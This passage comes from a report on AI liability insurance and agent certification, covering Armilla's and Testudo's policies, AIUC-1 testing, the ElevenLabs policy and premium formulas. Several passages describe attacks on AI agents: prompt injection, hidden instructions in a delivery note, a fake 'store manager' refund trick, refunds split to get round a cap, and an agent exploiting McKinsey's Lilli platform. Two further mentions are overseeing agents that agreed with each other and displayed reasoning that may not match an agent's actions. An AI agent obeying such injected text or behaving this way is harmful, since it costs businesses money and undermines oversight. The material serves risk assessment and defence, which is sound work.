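A customer had to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem before claiming from Armilla, but did not have to sue anyone. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners contrasted this with a typical E&O policy, under which the customer would have to sue the vendor to get at the cover. But the warranty excluded failures caused by cyberattacks, by adversarial attacks on the model, and by changes the vendor made after the assessment. The refund was also limited to what the customer had paid for the model, so a bank that paid $100,000 for a credit model and lost $2 million on the loans it approved could recover at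 most $100,000.

Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder in 2024 and launched its liability policy in April 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the policy covered legal defense and liability from hallucinations, drift and other "mechanical" failures, for US companies facing claims anywhere in the world. In January 2026, Armilla raised the limit to $25 million per company and added cover for privacy leaks that don't involve a hack, damage to other people's property, and investigations under AI laws, including fines where insurers can legally pay them (Armilla AI, 2026).

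Armilla AI's current product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, also lists a limit of $5 million per model, so a company with one chatbot can't buy more than $5 million of cover and would need at least five models to use the full $25 million. Settlements and defense costs both appear to count toward the limit.

Discrimination suits show how quickly $5 million could go. Araullo (2026), in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, recalls that iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 after its recruitment software rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age. That is about $1,800 each, and at the same rate $5 million would cover about 2,700 applicants. A pending age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applications, could include millions. (iTutorGroup's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, which sounds more like a rule that somebody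 wrote than a model going wrong, so it's unclear whether a policy for AI failures would have covered it.)

### What the three backers contribute

The insurers Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex back the liability policy. Chaucer has the clearest role. It leads the binder, the contract that gives Armilla authority to write policies. At Lloyd's, the lead insurer usually negotiates the terms and the others accept them. Chaucer also sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder, backed the warranty and helped design the liability policy.

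Axis Capital and Convex supply capital, but neither they nor Armilla appears to have published how much each supplies, so their names don't show who has much at stake. In February 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) named Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re as the backers of Armilla's products. Convex wasn't on that list and probably joined later. Swiss Re and Greenlight Re back the warranty, according to Armilla AI's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*.

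It is also unclear whether Armilla bears any of the losses itself.

### How Armilla assesses an applicant

Armilla has described its process only in pieces, on marketing pages and in interviews. It begins by questioning the applicant. Armilla AI's *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* lists the basic questions: what kinds of model the company uses, whether anyone has tested them under realistic conditions, and what damage a failure could do. Armilla also asks about past incidents. Armilla AI's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* explains that some evidence can come directly from software the applicant already uses to evaluate, monitor or secure its AI.

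Armilla then carries out a technical review of each system. For MKIII's loan model, it checked performance, fairness and robustness. The review should produce an estimate of how likely the model is to fail. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company has tested enough systems to estimate the chance of failure and the resulting losses for different uses, and so doesn't need years of past claims.

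By January 2026 Armilla had carried out more than 500 evaluations. If they were spread evenly over its seven priority sectors, that would be about 70 per sector, covering everything from credit scoring to support chatbots. This is a decent start for estimating error rates. But an evaluation ends before anyone sues, so it contains no information about what the errors would cost. Armilla seems to recognize this, since it announced a database of AI lawsuits to use alongside its evaluations (Armilla AI, 2025). Lawsuits still provide limited data. Researchers at George Washington University counted just over 150 in the US in five years, evidently using a narrower definition than Trout and colleagues, who count 800 consumer suits for 2025 alone.

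According to Global Reinsurance, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that most current evaluations measure how capable a model is at fixed tasks, while an insurer needs to know how it fails. Armilla partly addresses this by testing a company's own application for its intended use. Without seeing the tests, it is difficult to judge whether Armilla looks hard enough for failures.

Armilla then compares the results with the performance the applicant expects, and some systems don't get cover. Tom Graham, Chaucer's head of partnership, told the Financial Times that Chaucer would refuse systems it judged too prone to breakdown. For systems that qualify, Armilla sets a deductible, limits and a premium, which better governance can lower. It sometimes also writes a required level of accuracy into the policy.

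Armilla publishes its limits, its backers, the types of loss it covers and a few hypothetical claims. It does not appear to publish its tests, the scores an applicant needs, how those scores affect price, the share of applicants it refuses, or the full policy wording. State filings don't provide these details either, because Armilla sells through surplus lines insurers, which operate outside much of ordinary state regulation and generally don't have to file their wordings.

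### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

At the launch in 2025, Armilla told the Financial Times that the insurance would pay out only if the AI system performed worse than initially expected, for example if it fell from 95% correct answers to 85%. A single mistake would not trigger a payout. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss from a discount that the airline's chatbot invented, if the chatbot was found to have performed below expectations.

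This trigger is awkward for liability cover. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a month and gets 95% right still gives 500 wrong ones. A customer misled by one of them can sue just as easily as a customer misled after accuracy has dropped to 85%, and the court won't consider what accuracy the insurer expected. The company would be liable in both cases, but the policy would cover it only after the drop.

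Someone also has to measure the drop, because one customer's complaint is almost no evidence of it. If a reviewer checks 200 answers from a chatbot that is normally 95% accurate, about 10 should be wrong. Finding 30 wrong would be strong evidence of a decline, but 14 could easily be chance.

Insurers have a reason to exclude ordinary errors, because insurance is for accidents and a 5% error rate known in advance is closer to a running cost. But the resulting lawsuits are still uncertain, so an insurer could cover them for a premium, as insurers do for doctors and accountants, who also make mistakes at a fairly steady rate.

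Armilla may have moved in this direction. Its January 2026 announcement describes cover for losses from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance", which suggests that a hallucination alone might be enough. In one example on the current product page, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers bring a class action, and the insurance pays. That example doesn't mention an accuracy threshold, but another on the same page requires a purchasing agent to fall below a stated order accuracy. The sample covers in *Protecting AI Pioneers* mostly refer to "underperformance". A buyer should ask Armilla to state in writing whether a hallucination alone is enough, because ordinary errors could be nearly all of the risk for a stable chatbot.

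### One wrong answer under Vanguard

Vanguard AI, which Chaucer and Armilla launched in February 2026, combines two policies. Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O policy covers hacks, ransomware, outages and failures in technology services. Armilla's policy covers wrong outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents. The policies have separate limits, $25 million or more per company for AI and $10 million for cyber, so a large AI claim does not reduce the cover for a hack. According to Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026), the AI policy applies "where no cyber event has occurred", and pre-agreed rules divide mixed losses "by harm".

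The appliance maker's case closely resembles a scenario in Lockton's (2026) report with Armilla, in which a chatbot makes false warranty commitments with no breach or malicious act. If the model invented the five-year warranty, the claim should go to Armilla's policy. If the error meets the policy's definition of a failure and the deductible is, say, $25,000, the policy would pay $425,000 of the $450,000 in repairs and legal fees.

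If an intruder had broken into the company's systems and edited the warranty document that the chatbot reads, customers would have received the same wrong answer. But the loss would have resulted from a breach, so the claim would probably fall under the cyber policy instead.

The case would be harder if a user had instead typed instructions that tricked the chatbot into changing the warranty terms it gave to others, an attack known as prompt injection. Leung and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", a common test in cyber policies. If it does, there has been a cyber event and Chaucer's cyber policy should pay. Otherwise, the loss looks like a wrong output and falls under Armilla's policy.

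Technology services liability applies when a company sells the chatbot to somebody else. The appliance maker might sue its software vendor for connecting the chatbot to an out-of-date document. If the vendor had bought Vanguard, this mistake would look like a faulty service, which the E&O policy covers. But the appliance maker would probably also allege that the model gave wrong answers, and the claim would somehow have to be split between the two policies.

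Human error might fall outside both policies. Suppose an employee of the appliance maker uploaded the wrong warranty document and the chatbot repeated it accurately. Nobody broke in, the model worked as intended, and the company sells appliances, so it has provided no technology service.

The hardest case involves two kinds of harm. If the intruder who changed the warranty also stole customer records, the company might spend $200,000 investigating the breach and notifying customers, on top of the $450,000 for repairs and lawyers. Dividing the loss by type of harm suggests that the cyber policy pays the $200,000 and the AI policy pays for the false warranty. But under the other part of the description, the AI policy pays nothing if there was a cyber event. The detailed rules presumably settle this, but they are not public.

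The division also matters to the insurers. If Chaucer carried all of the cyber policy and 40% of the AI policy, moving $1 million of loss from the cyber policy to the AI policy would save it $600,000, which Axis Capital and Convex would have to pay. Fixed rules are useful partly because they limit disputes over how to divide a loss. They also address a question that Armilla AI's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* tells buyers to ask of any policy, which is whether it defines how to decide if AI caused a loss or leaves the insurer to decide after the claim arrives.

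Insurers need evidence to apply even good rules. In a report discussed in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM warn that ordinary computer logs may not be enough to reconstruct an AI incident. For the appliance maker, the useful records would be the customers' questions, the chatbot's replies, and a copy of the warranty document from that day. Without that copy, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot had invented the warranty or someone had tampered with the document.

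Not everyone thinks AI needs its own policy. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* argues that AI multiplies risks insurers already cover. In its view, a chatbot's leak of personal data is still a privacy incident, and its bad advice may still be an E&O matter. This is a sensible way to think about the harm, but it is less reassuring for a buyer whose E&O policy has a $25,000 limit for AI. Chubb itself is among the insurers that have reportedly asked regulators to approve AI exclusions.

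### The other sellers

Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, began writing policies in January 2026. Atrium, one of its backers, puts Testudo's limit at $9.25 million. The policy covers claims over generative AI output, and American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* reports that Testudo designed it to cover the same losses that Verisk's exclusion rules out.

Unlike Armilla, Testudo reviews applicants from the outside, using AI lawsuits to estimate their legal risk. Founder George Lewin-Smith told Insurance Times that it needs no connection to a company's internal systems and can quote the same day. This method is cheap and quick, and it uses evidence about what people sue over. Its weakness is adverse selection, because two retailers may look alike from the outside even if only one of them checks its chatbot's answers. Armilla's review should tell them apart,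 but if it costs anything like the old $10,000 to $20,000 fee, it will be hard to justify for a small policy.

Larger insurers have mostly added AI to policies they already sell. In September 2026, Beazley confirmed wording in its cyber and technology E&O policies that covers AI-driven attacks. This protects a company from criminals who use AI, which is a different risk from its own chatbot making a mistake. The same month, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

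The newest start-ups concentrate on agents. Harbor, based in San Francisco, raised $10 million in October 2026. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes its plan to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and back the remaining risk with its own money. Risking its own money would give Harbor a much stronger reason to judge risks well than an MGA on plain commission has. But even if it kept all $10 million for claims, ten losses of $1 million would use it up, so it will probably need other insurers before it can offer large limits.

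Klaimee, founded in 2026, audits an AI agent's performance and then insures it, according to FinTech Global's *Klaimee lands $5.5m to insure autonomous AI agents* (2026). Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* adds that Algorithmic Insurance Services arranges the insurance capacity. Y Combinator's *Mount* describes a similar start-up that wants to become an insurer itself. AIUC, which also tests agents before insuring them, offers up to $50 million in cover.

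In the table, a dash means that the detail is not readily available.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit | Who bears the loss | How it assesses risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Claims over AI errors, outputs and agents' actions | $25 million per company, $5 million per model | Chaucer, Axis Capital, Convex | Technical review of each system |
| Testudo | Claims over generative AI output | $9.25 million | Atrium, QBE, Apollo | External review and lawsuit data |
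| Beazley | AI-driven attacks, within cyber and technology E&O | — | Beazley | — |
| CFC | AI risks within its intellectual property policy | — | — | — |
| Harbor (planned) | Agent failures that its monitoring does not block | — | Harbor, at least in part | Continuous monitoring |
| Klaimee | Incidents in which an agent acts on its own | — | Insurers found through Algorithmic Insurance Services | Audit and score of the agent |

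### The missing claims record

The AI insurance market was tiny when Armilla entered it. According to Armilla AI's *AI Risks Becoming More Evident*, the consultancy Deloitte expected worldwide premiums of only about $40 million in 2024 and forecast $4.8 billion by 2032. A market that young and small can be fragile, since one claim for Armilla's full $25 million would have taken more than 60% of the premiums expected worldwide in 2024. Premiums have probably grown a good deal since then.

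None of the sellers in the table appears to have published its AI premiums, its loss ratio or an account of an AI claim it paid. The testimonials on Armilla's website come from vendors who say the warranty or assessment helped them win customers. Munich Re has been a little more open, since its underwriters have described some of their losses. Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that traditional insurers are already paying AI claims under policies that don't mention AI, but gave no amounts.

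Without claims data, an outsider can't tell whether the policies pay when they should. Leung and colleagues reviewed 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 AI threats, and classed Armilla as covering 30 of the threats, Testudo 22 and aiSure 12. These counts depend heavily on marketing, because a threat counted as covered if the seller's public material named it or used broad enough language. Leung and colleagues expect that a review of the actual contracts would find substantially less cover. aiSure's low count may only mean that its material describes its cover more precisely. Rejected claims would be at least as informative as paid ones, especially about Armilla's definition of underperformance.

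An outsider also can't tell whether the assessments work. Testing them would require comparing claims from companies that scored well with claims from those that scored badly, but the worst applicants never get a policy. A low loss ratio wouldn't prove that the assessments work yet either, because Armilla's oldest liability policies date from April 2025 and a lawsuit can take years to settle.

At this stage, an insurer could learn little about the right price even from a record with no claims. If it had sold 300 one-year policies and received no claims, the true claim rate could still be as high as 1% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. With an average claim of $1 million, the fair premium before expenses could be anywhere from almost nothing to $10,000.

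## Certification and testing of AI agents before cover is granted

Munich Re and Armilla gained most of their experience on systems that give answers. An agent can also move money, edit a database or send an email with little or no human supervision, so a mistake can do damage before anyone notices it.

A retailer might use an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and can pay a refund of up to $200. If a chatbot wrongly promises $200, the retailer can still dispute it before paying, but an agent that makes this mistake has already paid the money. It could make the same mistake 500 times overnight, at a cost of $100,000.

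The risk also depends on much more than the model. Trout and colleagues note that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways because their prompts and safeguards differ. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $20,000, the model's test scores stay the same, but the largest possible mistaken refund grows a hundredfold. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, argues that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a company has its agent under control. The assessment must also cover the agent's tools, permissions and memory, any other agents it works with, and the points at which a person must approve its actions.

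Permissions also affect how much damage an attacker can do. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform with over 40,000 users at the consultancy McKinsey. Within two hours it could read and change the database, including the instructions that governed the platform's AI. In *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), the software company Lovable and AIUC write that coding agents add another danger because the programs and database designs they produce interact directly with live systems, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read.

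### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC sells certification and insurance together. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company planned from its launch to offer a standard, audits against that standard, and liability cover priced according to how safe the agent is.

The standard, AIUC-1, had 49 controls in its January 2026 version, by the count in LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. They fall into six domains, which the Cloud Security Alliance and arc42's *AIUC-1* describe roughly as follows:

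- **Data and privacy:** leaks of customer data, and training on data without permission.
- **Security:** prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and unauthorized access.
- **Safety:** harmful outputs.
- **Reliability:** hallucinations and unauthorized tool calls, a tool call being any use the agent makes of other software.
- **Accountability:** logs, audit trails and human oversight.
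- **Society:** wider norms, ethics and regulation.

AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board uses a refund agent to illustrate some of the controls. Under D003, a retailer using such an agent would have to show how its system authorizes and checks each tool call, what limits it sets on the rate or size of payments, and that it logs every call. Human approval of sensitive refunds is a supplementary control. D004, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months for unauthorized actions, access to restricted information, and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope.

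A separate requirement, D001, deals with hallucinations. Trout and colleagues explain that it prescribes safeguards such as citations that users can see and a filter that checks whether answers are grounded in source material. The vendor's agent must also pass outside evaluations. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC, acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than ISO 42001, covers a narrower range of systems, and keeps changing.

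AIUC revises the AIUC-1 standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but certificates issued six months apart may reflect slightly different requirements. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) records that Cursor, which sells a coding agent, added AIUC-1 to its published certifications in August.

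### From audit to renewal

A vendor first chooses which agent to certify. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor a lot of freedom. A retailer, for example, could certify an agent that pays customers up to $200 and leave out the one that pays its suppliers.

The vendor chooses an AIUC-accredited auditor. The auditor reviews documents and evidence that the controls exist. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, according to Zeltser.

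The vendor then fixes the problems that the tests and the audit found. Trout and colleagues recommend two rounds of auditing, with time for fixes in between, and want insurers to help with them. A vendor that fixes the problems keeps its certificate and insurance terms. Otherwise, its premium may change or it may lose its cover at renewal.

Fixing the failures found in the first test is probably the most useful part of the process, but it makes the retest harder to interpret. Suppose a tester gets a refund by claiming to be the store manager, and the retailer adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore such claims. The agent will pass if the tester tries the same words again, but it might still give a refund to someone who claims to be the manager's lawyer. A retest is only informative if it includes attacks that whoever fixed the agent hasn't seen.

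A certified vendor can then seek insurance. Insurance Journal reports that the cost and availability of AIUC's cover depend on the audit results. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place every year.

Certification can be quick. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents, says that one of its customers certified an agent for property inquiries in four weeks. Agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification because the platform already has many of the safeguards.

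An agent can change significantly between quarterly tests. If the retailer raises its refund limit to $2,000 the day after a test, nearly three months could pass before the next one, and each mistaken refund could be ten times as large. In its response, AIUC recommends that financial institutions retest the affected parts of a system after any material change, such as a new model version, a different prompt, an added tool or a higher transaction limit. Insurers could reasonably require the same of policyholders, because otherwise they may cover a version of the agent that nobody has tested.

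### Four ways to test a refund agent

Trout and colleagues list four kinds of test that an underwriter might use. Each would reveal something different about the retailer's agent.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that gives comparable scores for different models. The retailer's model might follow instructions correctly on 94% of the tasks and a rival model on 90%. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks blunt instruments, good for sorting applications and spotting trends but less useful for pricing a particular system. A score of 94%, for example, doesn't show whether the agent will apply the retailer's rule against refunds on sale items.

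A performance evaluation tests the agent on the work it will do. The testers might write 2,000 realistic complaints, in about the mix the retailer expects, and check every decision against the refund policy. If the agent wrongly pays 30 of them, its rate of mistaken refunds is 1.5%, and the testers can add up the amounts. They should also count wrong refusals, since customers who are wrongly refused are the ones likely to sue. This is close to what Munich Re does, and drift can make the estimate inaccurate in the same way.

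Red teamers try to make the agent fail. One might hide an instruction in a delivery note that the agent reads. Another might find that the agent refuses to pay more than $200 at once but will pay $200 fifty times on the same order, for a total of $10,000. Testers need to persist because safeguards that hold at the first message often weaken by the tenth, as Trout and colleagues note.

The share of red-team attacks that succeed doesn't predict how often an agent will fail in use. If 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the share of wrong refunds may not be 4%, because most customers never attack the agent, while a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it repeatedly. Trout and colleagues instead use red teaming to estimate the worst that could happen. But a red team finds only the failures it has the time and skill to produce, and a more determined attacker may cause a worse one. A hard limit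 outside the agent gives a firmer ceiling. If the payment system blocks refunds beyond $5,000 a day, the retailer can't lose more than that through refunds in a day, however badly the agent behaves. The red team may be most useful for testing whether an attacker can get around that limit.

Chaos testing introduces faults to see how the system copes. The tester could make a retailer's payment system send a refund and then report an error. If the refund agent tries again, the customer gets the money twice. If the retailer has another agent that checks refunds for fraud, the tester could feed it false data and see whether the refund agent notices. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents each correctly identified the same scam, but then agreed with each other instead of checking independently and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Chaos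 testing probably adds less for a lone agent with one tool.

An underwriter needs the performance evaluation to estimate how often the agent will fail, and the red-team results and payment limits to judge how much a failure could cost. AIUC advises companies to record what an agent did and not to rely on the reasoning it displays, which may not match the steps that led to the action. After a mistaken refund, for example, a log of the payment request, the order data and the permissions in force is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

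### The ElevenLabs policy

On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an active insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, so the title of TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) is incorrect.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The testers modeled the scenarios on real AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents are robust, but its announcement doesn't give the number of failures, the pass mark, or the fixes the company had to make.

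The tests come to about 417 per category if they were spread evenly. Even if the agents had passed all 417 in a category, their true failure rate on that kind of test could still be as high as about 0.7%, at the 95% confidence level. More than three million voice agents run on the platform. If each received one comparable call a year, a 0.7% failure rate would mean over 20,000 failures. An insurer would want to know which few of these would lead to a claim.

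TBPN Digest says the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. Traditional insurers back the policy, so they presumably bear most or all of the losses, but neither ElevenLabs nor TBPN Digest names them. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* refers only to "leading insurers".

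It's hard to tell who ElevenLabs' policy insures. Coverager describes cover for the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, while ElevenLabs encourages those customers to get their own AIUC-1 certificates. If a retailer built a phone agent on the platform and it promised refunds the retailer doesn't give, the retailer might be able to claim under ElevenLabs' policy, or the policy might cover ElevenLabs only if the retailer sued it. The announcement doesn't make clear which, or give the limit, deductible, premium or exclusions. AIUC advertises limits of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought less. If all its customers share one limit, even $50 million might not be enough.

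### Whether inspection lowers losses

The case for this testing is that companies that are tested should have fewer and smaller losses. AI insurance is too new to provide evidence of this, so Trout and colleagues look to cyber insurance, where some insurers now continuously scan their policyholders' systems and warn them of weaknesses.

Trout and colleagues use US regulators' data on the 20 largest cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024 to compare the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios to the quarter with the highest. The gap was 53 percentage points in 2019 and widened to 74 during the surge of ransomware attacks in 2020, then narrowed as insurers raised prices. The average loss ratio in the quarter with the highest ratios peaked at 101%, meaning that claims and related legal costs exceeded premiums. They take the spread as a sign that disciplined underwriting and help with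 security led to fewer and smaller claims.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Each quartile of the 20 insurers contains only five, and an insurer gets into the best quartile by having a good year, so the best five would beat the worst five even if all 20 were equally skilled. If chance alone made each insurer's loss ratio vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 22 points, the expected gap between the top and bottom quartiles would be about 53 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, which seems plausible in a year of very large ransomware claims, the expected gap would be about 73 points.

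The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers stayed in the best quartile year after year. Trout and colleagues mention Corvus and Beazley, which combine insurance with security services and have reported low loss ratios. Their results are a useful clue, but two successful companies are too few to show how the approach works in general.

Prices also affect loss ratios. The insurer in the thousand-chatbot example had a loss ratio of 67%. If it had charged $4,000 a firm instead of $3,000 and kept every customer, the ratio would have fallen to 50% without preventing any mistakes. Selecting customers would have lowered it further. If the insurer had covered only the 500 careful firms at the original price, it would have expected $500,000 in claims on $1.5 million in premiums, or 33%. The careless firms would still have made mistakes, and others would have paid for the losses.

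Trout and colleagues accept that pricing explains some of the spread but argue that it can't explain all of it. They attribute the rest to risk selection, compulsory security measures and advice to policyholders. Which of these is responsible hardly matters for an insurer's profits, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that insurance will make AI safer, because selection can improve an insurer's results without reducing the total harm.

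Their other evidence is a survey of German businesses, taken from a report by Allianz Commercial, part of an insurance group. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. This evidence is better in one respect, because it compares losses directly and doesn't depend on premiums.

This still isn't a controlled comparison, because firms that buy cyber insurance may be larger or take security more seriously. A change in which firms have insurance could explain why the two groups' losses grew at different rates, though a constant difference between the groups wouldn't. If insurers began to turn away firms without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), the insured group would look safer even if no firm had changed its security. Some firms probably did adopt the measure to get cover, which would be a real improvement,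 but we can't separate the two effects using the survey figures.

Several scholars doubt that insurers do much to prevent losses. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurance is a poor substitute for safety regulation, partly because insurers can often protect themselves by pricing or excluding a risk without reducing it. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) raised similar doubts about AI insurance, drawing on the disappointing record of cybersecurity.

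Trout and colleagues reply that crime insurance has a special problem, because a company with ransomware cover may be more willing to pay, which makes ransomware more profitable and encourages attacks. No criminal is involved when an agent misreads a refund policy, so insurers might do better at preventing that kind of loss. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, where an attacker can look for the agents that are most profitable to attack. Trout and colleagues themselves expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse of AI.

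Trout and colleagues also concede a point to the skeptics, which is that when insurers compete hard for customers, one that demands better security risks losing business to one that doesn't. They think that if cyber insurers had agreed on minimum requirements earlier, multi-factor authentication might have spread sooner and the ransomware surge might have been smaller. AI insurers will face the same temptation to relax their requirements, and an expensive quarterly test is an obvious one to drop.

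AI insurers' most encouraging precedent comes from medicine. After malpractice premiums for anesthesiologists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the profession pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong, and rewarded safer practices with lower premiums. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment and training would have saved lives anyway. The project also had many claims to study, which AI insurers don't yet have.

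### When the certifier also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most serious question about AIUC-1, and reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees a conflict of interest at every step.

A vendor that fails the tests is unlikely to buy insurance, and one that finds them too hard may not come back. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous. Vendors also choose their auditors, and may prefer one that promises a quick and easy audit. Customers may also put pressure on the contents of the standard. AIUC added its voice controls in January 2026, a few weeks before it announced a voice company as its first insured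 customer. An outsider can't tell how much influence the customer had, and the change could have been a sensible response to a new kind of customer.

AIUC's founders say they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. The strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC is paid, which isn't clear. If it works on commission, as many managing general agents do, the insurers behind it would bear nearly all of a loss. Suppose a vendor pays a $200,000 premium, and AIUC receives $30,000 of it plus a $10,000 bonus if claims stay low. A $5 million claim would cost the insurers $5 million, and AIUC would lose its $10,000 bonus.

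That understates the damage to AIUC, which could lose its insurers' trust and then have nothing to sell. Still, the insurers have the strongest reason to check the tests. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance because it would put insurers' own capital behind the assessment of risk. In AIUC's case, this works only if the insurers examine the test results closely rather than simply accept the certificate.

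AIUC has some safeguards. Outside firms such as BSI and Schellman carry out the audits, and a consortium helps develop the AIUC-1 standard. Its members include Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author also belongs to it. Companies that buy agents have good reason to want strict requirements, although some members also sell agents. dennisahking's *Agentic AI gets a trust mark. Does it mean anything?* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry in June 2026, so buyers can now look up whether a vendor is certified.

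None of these removes AIUC's control over the central decisions. AIUC still accredits the auditors, whereas independent accredited bodies certify companies against ISO 42001. A registry can confirm that a certificate exists, but it doesn't repeat the tests. AIUC could ease the concern by letting an outside body accredit its auditors, publishing how many applicants fail, and eventually comparing claims involving agents that tested well with claims involving agents that tested badly.

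Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares the company with the independent bodies that crash-test cars and with Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical appliances. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," Kvist told Goldman. Property insurers helped to found UL in 1894. They paid for the fires that bad appliances caused, so they had a direct reason to want strict tests. AIUC probably has less at stake in its own test results, since other insurers back its cover.

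AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC's $15 million seed round, and Kvist was an early Anthropic employee. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has since raised another $40 million. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so its certificates don't directly assess Anthropic, but the connection could still matter after an accident. If a certified agent built on Anthropic's Claude paid thousands of false refunds, an investigator would have to decide whether the model or the retailer's setup was at fault, and one with ties to Anthropic would have a conflict of interest. The conflict would be much more serious if AIUC ever underwrote Anthropic itself.

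## Turning test results into a premium

An underwriter who has tested an agent still has to set a premium, and agents change too quickly for past claims to be much of a guide. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, when an annual policy comes up for renewal, the best agents can do tasks about ten times as long as when the insurer priced it.

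Claims also arrive late. If an agent made a mistake in March 2025 and the lawsuit took two years, the insurer would learn the cost in 2027. The best models could manage tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The insurer can't tell from this improvement whether its old claims overstate or understate future losses, because a better agent may make fewer mistakes, but its owner may also trust it with bigger payments.

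METR's growth estimate looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty about human working times, though the task lengths themselves were much less certain. Even if the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, task lengths would still grow by a factor of between eight and thirteen each year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents do in real jobs. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's trend gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work, and OpenAI's figure was also growing more slowly. If Naam is right, claims data will stay useful for longer than METR's estimate implies, although a customer can still make them obsolete immediately by giving its agent a new tool.

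Insurers can use older cases to estimate what an AI mistake will cost, including cases that involved no AI. Trout and colleagues point out, for example, that the legal risk is much the same when a chatbot copies a protected text as when an employee does. But insurers have to use tests to estimate how often the AI will make mistakes.

### The formula

Trout and colleagues combine these estimates in a formula:

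**premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

Suppose a bank wants to insure an agent that handles 5 million customer conversations a year. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Where the figure comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of an incident | Past incidents, with red teaming for the worst cases | $40,000 |
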